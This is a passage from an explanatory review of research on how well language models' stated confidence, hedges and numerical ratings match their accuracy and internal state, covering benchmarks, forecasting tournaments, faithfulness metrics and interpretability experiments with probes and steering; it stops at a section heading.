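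Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, show the same pattern. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the models' confidence ratings were below 50%, and the ratings were concentrated on a few high values even for wrong answers. This starting distribution, which the researchers call the model's confidence prior, matters for later training because a model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no feedback on whether 30% would have been a good rating.

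They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibration. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model like this can be well calibrated on one test and badly overconfident on another, even if it rates its answers the same way on both.

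### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a test of 2,500 very difficult questions in dozens of subjects. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another language model checks the answer against the official one. The procedure follows SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. On SimpleQA, answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models still overstated their confidence.

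The exam uses a root-mean-square calibration error:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − confₘ)² )

The symbols are the same as in the ECE formula. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so this error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026. The last column of the table adds each model's accuracy to its calibration error. The sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident by the same amount at every confidence level. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on that average.

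| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |

Gemini's calibration error is 33 points lower than that of Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, and its accuracy is 40 points higher. The higher accuracy could explain the lower error even if both models state the same confidence. But a model can also state lower confidence without being more accurate. In Scale AI's results from August 2025, two models that each got about a fifth of the questions right had calibration errors of 34% and 72%.

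These errors probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use, because the exam accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of just those 200, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error would be 80%. The models in the table are newer than the ones used to screen the questions, but they may share many of the same weaknesses. An outside review also estimated that the official answers to about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong.

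### Before and after a task

People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots in five studies. In three of the studies, participants estimated their score before and after the task. They got feedback in a short practice round but not during the task. The table gives the average number of right answers and the average estimates.

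| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Right answers | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
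| 30 questions about an unnamed university | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates in all three tasks, but the estimates became clearly more accurate only for the sketches. After the trivia questions, people thought they had got fewer than 11 right, which is the number guessing would produce because each question had two options.

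ChatGPT raised its estimate sharply after the sketches and barely changed it after the other tasks. Gemini raised its estimate after every task, even the sketches, where it correctly identified only about one in twenty. Sonnet also raised its estimates, which made them more accurate for trivia but less accurate for the university questions. Haiku lowered its estimates, and they became more accurate in both of its tasks.

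Haiku's results contradict *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article about the study, which reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust. But Haiku was still poor at rating individual answers. On the trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance, while Sonnet's was 0.65.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how hard a task felt, a cue that chatbots presumably lack. The results fit this idea but don't establish it. Each chatbot's 100 runs of the trivia and university tests were repeated samples from one system, not independent participants. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

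### Forecasts of real events

When someone asks a model for the probability that a company will go public by March, the probability is the whole answer rather than a rating of a separate answer. People can later judge how good it was by what happens.

The other two studies by Cash and colleagues tested predictions of future events. Over nine weeks of American football games, ChatGPT estimated that 67.1% of its predictions would be right, and 66.4% were. Its AUROC was only 0.55, so its confidence barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, estimated 65.7% and achieved 56.7%. On nine Oscar categories, Gemini estimated that it would get 6.13 right on average and got exactly 6.13. This match is weak evidence, because all fifteen runs were about the same nine awards.

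Larger tests come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and for bots that forecast using language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

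Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, multiplied by 100. Suppose two forecasters predict events that happen 80% of the time, and one gives them 99% while the other gives 80%. The overconfident forecaster scores 21 points more than the other when an event happens and 300 points less when it doesn't, which averages to 43 points less per question. A near tie with professionals therefore suggests that the bot team was not wildly overconfident. The near tie doesn't show that the team was well calibrated, because the score also rewards knowing more about the events, which could make up for some overconfidence.

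The result also applies only to a combination of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. Combining forecasts can itself improve calibration. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the median of a team's forecasts, so one bot's extreme forecast has little effect. The bot that won the spring 2026 tournament also combined several of its own runs. A user who asks a chatbot for a probability once doesn't get the benefit of combining either bots or runs.

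The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about accuracy on its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Superforecasters are people who have predicted events exceptionally well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, praises the bots' use of historical frequencies but notes they are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

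*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a calibration curve for a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, based on 3,020 responses. Stated confidences below 50% were nearly calibrated, but higher ones were too high. Answers given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time, and those given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.093. This is a small model, so its curve may not resemble those of the best forecasting bots.

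### Why forecasts can be better calibrated than trivia answers

Historical frequencies probably explain part of the difference. A model can draw on records of how often football favourites win or companies miss a deadline, and a forecast close to that frequency will be roughly calibrated even if it uses little other information. No such record exists of how often this model is right about obscure television stations, so it may instead repeat the high percentages that people tend to state.

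The form of the question also affects how accurate the percentage is. On a trivia question, the model rates an answer it chose itself, whereas the writer of a yes-or-no forecasting question chooses the event for it. Choosing the answer with the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high. Suppose three answers are equally likely to be right, but the model's rough estimates are 25%, 30% and 45%. It will choose the third and report 45%, although the true chance is 33%.

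Prompts for forecasting can also counteract overconfidence. Before its own bots give a probability, Metaculus has them state what would happen if nothing changed, then describe one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. It also reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

If these explanations are right, a model shouldn't be well calibrated when it predicts its own future abilities and has no past frequency to use. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested such a case by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They told the model to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state that chance for each one. They then removed problems that had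 already been solved or had no clear answer, which left 87.

The model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted formal versions of all nine solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 50% for every problem would have given 0.25 and stating 10% would have given 0.093. The model often treated a promising reduction of a problem as nearly a proof. It gave its highest rating, 90%, to a problem that it reduced to inequalities it couldn't prove.

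A calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions should come true 60% of the time even if it only states chances of at least 50%, so that requirement doesn't excuse the gap. The ratings did help to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the size of this advantage is uncertain, but a mathematician with limited time would have done better to start with the highest-rated problems.

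## Do a model's hedges match its own internal confidence?

Chatbots express doubt in words more often than in percentages, but their wording usually doesn't match their internal confidence well. Most models state nearly everything without hedging unless the prompt asks for hedges, and the hedges they then add only weakly predict whether they would give the same answer again.

### Scoring one answer

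Yona and colleagues compare how certain an answer sounds with how often the model contradicts it when asked again. For an answer R that makes n separate claims, the score is

faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Here dec(Aᵢ) is the decisiveness of claim Aᵢ, and conf(Aᵢ) is its sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it.

Suppose a user asks when Barack Obama was born, and 12 of 20 repeated answers agree with "1961", so the model's internal confidence is 0.6. "It was 1961" has a decisiveness of about 1, so it scores 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. The same answer scores about 1 with a hedge that readers take to mean 60%, but 0.6 with one they take to mean 20%, because the formula penalizes too much doubt as heavily as too little.

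Asking people to rate how decisive every answer is would be slow, so another language model does it. Yona and colleagues (2024) found that their judge model's ratings of common hedges generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret them. However, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2024 scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for a revised version. The early scores for hedged answers are therefore rough, though flat assertions are easy to rate.

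A single number also can't show that readers disagree about what "likely" means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a Beta distribution, the kind of curve used earlier for coins, and proposes a different measure of faithfulness based on it.

### Scoring a whole model

Averaging these scores over many questions can overstate how well a model's hedges match its internal confidence. If the model always sounds certain, its score on each answer equals its internal confidence in that answer. On easy questions, where that confidence averages 0.95, the model would score 0.95 without ever expressing doubt.

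Yona and colleagues therefore use a second measure, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then average the ten results, so each bin counts equally however few answers it contains. For a model that always sounds certain, the bins average about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which gives a cMFG of 0.5.

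The same reasoning gives the score for any fixed level of decisiveness d:

cMFG = 1 − ∫₀¹ |d − v| dv = ½ + d − d²

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always fully certain | 0.50 |
| Always at a level readers take to mean 90% | 0.59 |
| At a random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always at a level readers take to mean 50% | 0.75 |
| At a level equal to its internal confidence | 1.00 |

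Papers on the subject usually treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, or one that switches at random between total certainty and total denial. But a model that attached "the chances are about even" to every answer would score 0.75, and its wording would be just as uninformative. So a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 shows that a model has stopped sounding certain about everything, but not that it hedges on the answers it is less confident in. To show that, researchers also need to check whether the decisiveness of its wording rises and falls with its internal confidence.

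### Asking models to hedge

The 2024 study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Hedging was warranted on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, because even the highest average internal confidence was only about 0.8.

The researchers then told the models to hedge when uncertain, with or without worked examples. Only two of the 20 results exceeded 0.6, GPT-4's 0.63 and Gemini Ultra's 0.70, both on PopQA. Gemini Ultra's score fell back to 0.53 when the prompt included worked examples. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge others that changed when they were asked again.

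*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to hedge. Further training, covered in a later section, raised the scores to as high as 0.79.

*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including mathematics, science and common sense. When the models were not asked to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. When they were asked, using the best of several simple requests for each model and set of questions, their average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The wording of the request made little consistent difference.

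Liu and colleagues then tried prompts based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. These prompts tell the model that it is precisely aware of its own uncertainty, and the most successful version adds examples of hedges. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the prompts and used them as system instructions. The table gives cMFG scores on PopQA, with ranges where GPT-4o's and Claude's prompts gave different results.

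| Model | Simple request to hedge | With examples of hedges | With the metacognitive description | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Either addition produced at least half of the total gain. The prompts also largely preserved accuracy, and human judges preferred their answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. But no score in the table exceeds 0.75, which a model would get by hedging every answer to the same moderate degree. The prompts clearly make models sound less certain, which may be why people preferred the answers, but we can't tell from these scores whether the models learned which answers to hedge.

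Liu and colleagues also tested methods designed to make confidence match accuracy. Two of them reduced cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29, and the researchers conclude that calibrating a model against the truth can make its wording less faithful. The drop is suspiciously large, though, because even the worst possible wording scores about 0.25 if every bin contains answers. Empty bins probably lowered most of these scores.

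### Does a hedge keep the same meaning?

A model could use hedges consistently but differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" only when nearly all its repeated answers agreed, it would score poorly on the usual measure of faithfulness, but a user who learned this pattern could still judge correctly how confident it was.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 question sets. For each model and question set, the researchers averaged the sampling agreement of all sentences containing a given hedge. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with agreements of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its average would be 0.6. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

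Within one set of questions, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the confidence behind new sentences with that hedge fairly well. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11, but it rose to 0.26 when the researchers applied averages from one set to another. This was partly because the meanings of hedges shifted with difficulty. For eight of the 13 models, the average confidence behind a hedge had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the model's accuracy across the sets, so "probably" tended to go with higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

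The averages for different hedges were also close together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% of their mean. If the mean were 0.8, most of the averages would lie between about 0.74 and 0.86, so "almost certainly" and "possibly" could differ only slightly. The models' confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each set, so the averages were not close simply because the models were equally confident about everything.

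For many models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge. For 11 models, the average correlation between hedge rankings on different sets was 0.68 or higher, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

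When the researchers repeated the test on four models with a metacognitive prompt, the averages for different hedges moved even closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This fits the suspicion that such prompts mostly make models hedge more, rather than choose their hedges more carefully.

### Numerical ratings

Asking a model for a number avoids the vagueness of words, but the number also tends to match its internal confidence poorly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The average correlation was 0.135, and a correlation that size accounts for only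 about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

The correlation was higher, at 0.48, when the researchers averaged the ratings and probabilities for each combination of task, model and prompt. This was largely because post-trained models had higher averages than pretrained ones on both measures. Among the post-trained models alone, the correlation was about zero. The ratings are poor at identifying doubtful answers, but a developer who saw only the averages might trust them to do so.

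Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model rates an answer 9 whether its internal probability is 0.70, 0.90 or 0.99, nobody can tell which from the rating. Models whose ratings were more spread out tended to have ratings that correlated better with their internal probabilities, but were further from them on average. Starting the prompt with criticism, approval or irrelevant text raised the ratings and weakened their connection with the probabilities. Telling models that their ratings should reflect the probabilities in their final layer made no significant difference.

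The ratings can still help when combined across several answers to the same question. On the same eight tasks, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and the most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. When the researchers weighted each vote by the model's rating, accuracy rose to 78.3%. Weighting the votes by three verbal levels, from "Uncertain" to "Very confident", gave 75.3%.

### Reasoning models

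Reasoning models are harder to test. Two attempts at the same problem may go through different steps, so researchers can't simply compare one attempt with another. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* divides the text into steps and has Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the decisiveness of each. It then compares these ratings with three measures of internal confidence:

- The hidden-state measure uses the network's hidden activity to find which parts of a step depend on the previous one, and averages the token probabilities there. It then gives this result a weight of 0.4 and the running confidence from earlier steps a weight of 0.6.
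- The token measure looks at how sharply the model favours one next token. It averages minus the logarithm of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the other four are tiny and the score is high. The researchers divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1.
- The resampling measure restarts the model ten times from the same point in its reasoning and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

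The study tested seven models on Humanity's Last Exam and four other sets of questions, which covered mathematics, graduate-level science, law and multi-step reasoning about stories. The table shows results for two of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, on Humanity's Last Exam and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Decisiveness and internal confidence are averages over the reasoning steps.

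| Model and questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Hidden-state measure | Token measure | Resampling measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-8B was right 6% of the time, with an average decisiveness of 0.68. Many steps in a failed solution are routine and correct, so the 0.68 doesn't mean the model claimed a 68% chance of being right. Still, the wording of the steps gave readers little warning of how often the final answers were wrong. The decisiveness of the wording was also close to all three averages of the model's internal confidence, so a mismatch between the two was not the main problem here.

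On the same exam, QwQ-32B's wording looks far too hesitant by the hidden-state measure, with a gap of 0.28 between the averages, but nearly right by the token measure, with a gap of 0.06. Across all the models and tasks, the correlation between a step's decisiveness and its internal confidence was 0.45 with the token measure, 0.21 with the hidden-state measure and 0.16 with resampling. The researchers suggest that the token measure correlates best because both it and the decisiveness rating depend on the surface form of the text.

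The absolute gaps deserve some caution because the researchers chose the divisor of 8 in the token measure to suit the range of values in early experiments. With a divisor of 10, an average of 0.73 would fall to roughly 0.6, and wording that had looked slightly too cautious would look overconfident.

The study also replaces cMFG with cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model actually uses. This is sensible, because if empty bins counted as zero, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1 would score only 0.4 on the original measure. But cMFG* also gives higher scores to constant wording. If confidence ran from 0.6 to 0.9 and stayed the same throughout each answer, a fixed decisiveness of 0.75 would score about 0.93. The models' scores, mostly between 0.64 and 0.79, are therefore not comparable with the earlier cMFG results and are less impressive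 than they look.

Training on long examples of reasoning made models sound more doubtful without making them less confident internally. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while its hidden-state confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model questioned and corrected itself more often, and its typical response grew from about 800 tokens to 7,300. A reader who took "wait, maybe I should reconsider" as a sign of real doubt would often be misled. The result also held for a Qwen model, though this comparison used only the hidden-state and token measures.

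Metacognitive prompts raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME from 63% to 77%, but their average effect on cMFG* was about zero under all three measures.

### Alternatives to a hedge

A model can also match its wording to its confidence by giving a less specific answer. If 12 of 20 answers give 1961 as Obama's birth year and the other eight give 1960 or 1962, "in the early 1960s" contradicts none of them. The model's internal confidence in that answer is therefore 1, and it can faithfully state it without a hedge. Yona and colleagues asked models to answer at a level of detail that matched their knowledge, but the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54.

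A model could also list the possible answers, so that the user learns what the right answer might be if the first one is wrong. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *SelfReflect*, asked whether a model can summarize every answer it might give and how likely each one is. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might reply that it is 75% sure of Paris, but that Toulouse and Marseille are also possible.

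Their measure tests whether such a summary carries the same information as the answers. The researchers collect 50 answers to a question, such as "Who was Australia's first prime minister?" They take another answer from the same model, remove a word and ask a second language model to fill the gap: "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." The second model does this once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. In their example, it gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after the summary, but 78% and 18% after the answers. The score is the distance between these two sets of probabilities, averaged over many gaps and questions, so a perfect summary would score zero.

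Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models and found that none could reliably describe in advance the range of answers it would give if asked the same question repeatedly. Prompting, step-by-step reasoning and further training all failed to solve the problem. The models wrote text that looked like a summary of their uncertainty, but the alternatives they listed were arbitrary and didn't match the answers they gave when asked repeatedly. When the researchers sampled several answers and gave them back to the model, however, it summarized them well. A chatbot could use this method today, but it would have to generate several answers to each question.

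### What sampling agreement measures

Sampling agreement depends on the randomness settings, which is an objection to all the results that rely on it. Suppose a model's two possible answers are single tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. The first answer's share rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.1. The faithfulness score of the same unhedged sentence from the same model therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.98.

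Eikema and colleagues sample directly from the model's own probabilities, because other methods add biases. This makes a temperature of 1 a natural choice, at least for a pretrained model, since training fitted those probabilities to text. The argument is weaker after post-training, which changes the probabilities for reasons other than fitting text. It also doesn't apply to *MetaFaith*, where the 20 comparison answers came from beam search, which looks for the most probable sequences instead of drawing at random. An answer that the model would almost never give could be one of the 20 and count for 5% of the comparison. Liu and colleagues list the effect of temperature as a question for further work.

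Another defence is to claim less for the measure. Kirchhof and colleagues say that by a model's beliefs they mean only the answers it could give if sampled many times. Users can then learn from a hedge whether asking again might bring a different answer, but only if the researchers sample with the same settings as the product.

The strongest negative result holds however internal confidence is measured. A model that never hedges sounds equally certain in every answer, so its wording can't track any measure of confidence that varies from question to question. The conclusions about models that do hedge are less secure, because the same hedges can look well chosen under one measure and badly chosen under another.

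### Faithful and wrong

Faithfulness can conflict with warning the reader about an error. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned false claims from conspiracy channels and repeats them consistently. Adding an appropriate warning to those claims would lower the model's faithfulness score.

They defend the standard partly on grounds of honesty, since such a warning would misrepresent the model's internal state. They also argue that requiring a model's wording to match its accuracy is too demanding. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would have to hedge them all equally, which would make the hedges useless.

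The second argument is too strong. Models can partly separate right answers from wrong ones, so hedges based on the chance of being right needn't all be the same. But such hedges require questions with known answers. Faithfulness can be measured by how often a model's sampled answers agree, so it is easier to pursue when nobody has checked the answers.

The argument from honesty matters most to someone who wants to know what the model would say if asked again, but a patient asking about a drug dose mainly wants to know whether the dose is right.

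## Is stated confidence read from the model's internal state?

A model's hedges could match its internal confidence without depending on it. Suppose a model learns to write "I think" whenever a question contains a rare name. Its answers to repeated questions also vary most for rare names, because its training text contained few facts about them. The hedges would earn a good faithfulness score because they appear where its answers vary, even though they depend only on the name. But if the training text described an obscure village many times, the model would give the same answer about it every time and still hedge.

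Wording counts as a report of an internal state only if it depends on that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this requirement grounding, meaning that if the internal state were different, the description would change accordingly.

A probe can't show whether a network uses the signal the probe detects, so researchers also change the network's activity. They can add a chosen pattern to it (steering), replace part of it with an average, or copy in activity from another question. If the report or the behaviour then changes in the expected direction, and similar changes elsewhere in the network don't have that effect, the signal is probably part of the cause.

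### Changing the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues applied this test to abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in four phases. The main results come from GPT-4o. For the steering phase they used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, because steering requires access to a network's activity.

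In the first phase, the model had to choose an answer, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to its choice and corrected that probability with temperature scaling. In a separate request, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale.

The second phase added the option to abstain. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. When its first-phase probability was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. At a probability of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers also tested explanations like the rare-name rule by measuring each question's difficulty, the amount of relevant material in outside sources, and features of its wording and topic. Confidence had roughly ten times the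 effect of any of these. Still, accuracy on the questions GPT-4o chose to answer rose only to 69.1%.

In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's activity. They took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted its average activity on the second set from its average on the first. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

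This shows that the activity controls abstention, but the pattern may partly represent a readiness to abstain, since the researchers built it from the difference between answering and abstaining. The two sets of questions differed more in the probability of the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), which is some evidence that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting between the abstention option and the answers. That figure adds little, because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so such a shift is nearly the same thing as a change in abstention.

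In the fourth phase, the researchers told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase probability still predicted whether it would abstain. But it abstained much more than the instructions required. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Low thresholds had almost no effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

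The first-phase ratings also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, which included DeepSeek and Qwen models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did, and the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, probes could predict both measures from the model's activity just before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal signal.

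### Where a rating comes from

These results are about a model's choice to abstain, so they don't show how it produces a confidence rating. A model might assess its answer only when asked for a rating, or it might do so as it finishes the answer and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions.

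The researchers focused on the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity there can't depend on a later request for a rating. When they copied this activity from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell. Copying in the opposite direction raised it. Copying between questions with similar ratings did not produce these shifts, and neither did copying at the next token.

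They also blocked the position that produces the rating from drawing on parts of the earlier text. With a short prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed at most about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The rating therefore seems to come largely from an assessment the network has already made.

That assessment contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Steering just before the answer did not change the rating, although steering at that position had changed abstention in the earlier experiment. The two results are compatible because the decision to abstain was the next token in the earlier experiment, while here the whole answer comes before the rating.

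Probes could also decode confidence at positions where steering had no effect, so a probe alone can't establish that a model uses a signal. Gemma's ratings depended on an internal assessment but were only moderately good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### Signals that don't reach the rating

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miranda Muqing Miao and Lyle Ungar looked for where information about accuracy gets lost in three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence the model would state.

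Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. Cosine similarity compares two directions, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar take this as evidence of a failed readout.

Two signals can still be related when their directions are at right angles. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the network's activity and another reads only the second. Their directions are at right angles, but if the two numbers rise and fall together, so do the readings. The low similarity shows that the network doesn't use one shared direction for accuracy and stated confidence. Finding out whether stated confidence follows accuracy requires comparing the values themselves.

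The relationship also depended on the prompt. For directions calculated from differences between average activity, the similarity reached +0.26 with a prompt for a rating alone, but fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt for both a rating and a solution. The cause of this difference is unclear. Miao and Ungar attribute it to interference from reasoning, but their prompt puts the rating first, so the model gives its rating before writing any reasoning.

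Steering along the stated-confidence direction changed the ratings. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward steering and 86% with the strongest upward steering. The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the rating towards it. This reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The improvement shows that the activity contained useful information about accuracy, but not that the models could use it unaided, because the researchers trained the probe on measured accuracy and used it to steer the ratings themselves.

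Models differ in how much information is lost between their internal state and their stated confidence. For Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli found that a probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on the same trivia questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found an AUROC of about 0.76 for both in its forecasting model, but the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. So Gemma's stated confidence lost most of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones, while the forecasting model's kept it but was less well calibrated than the probe.

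### Parts that push ratings up

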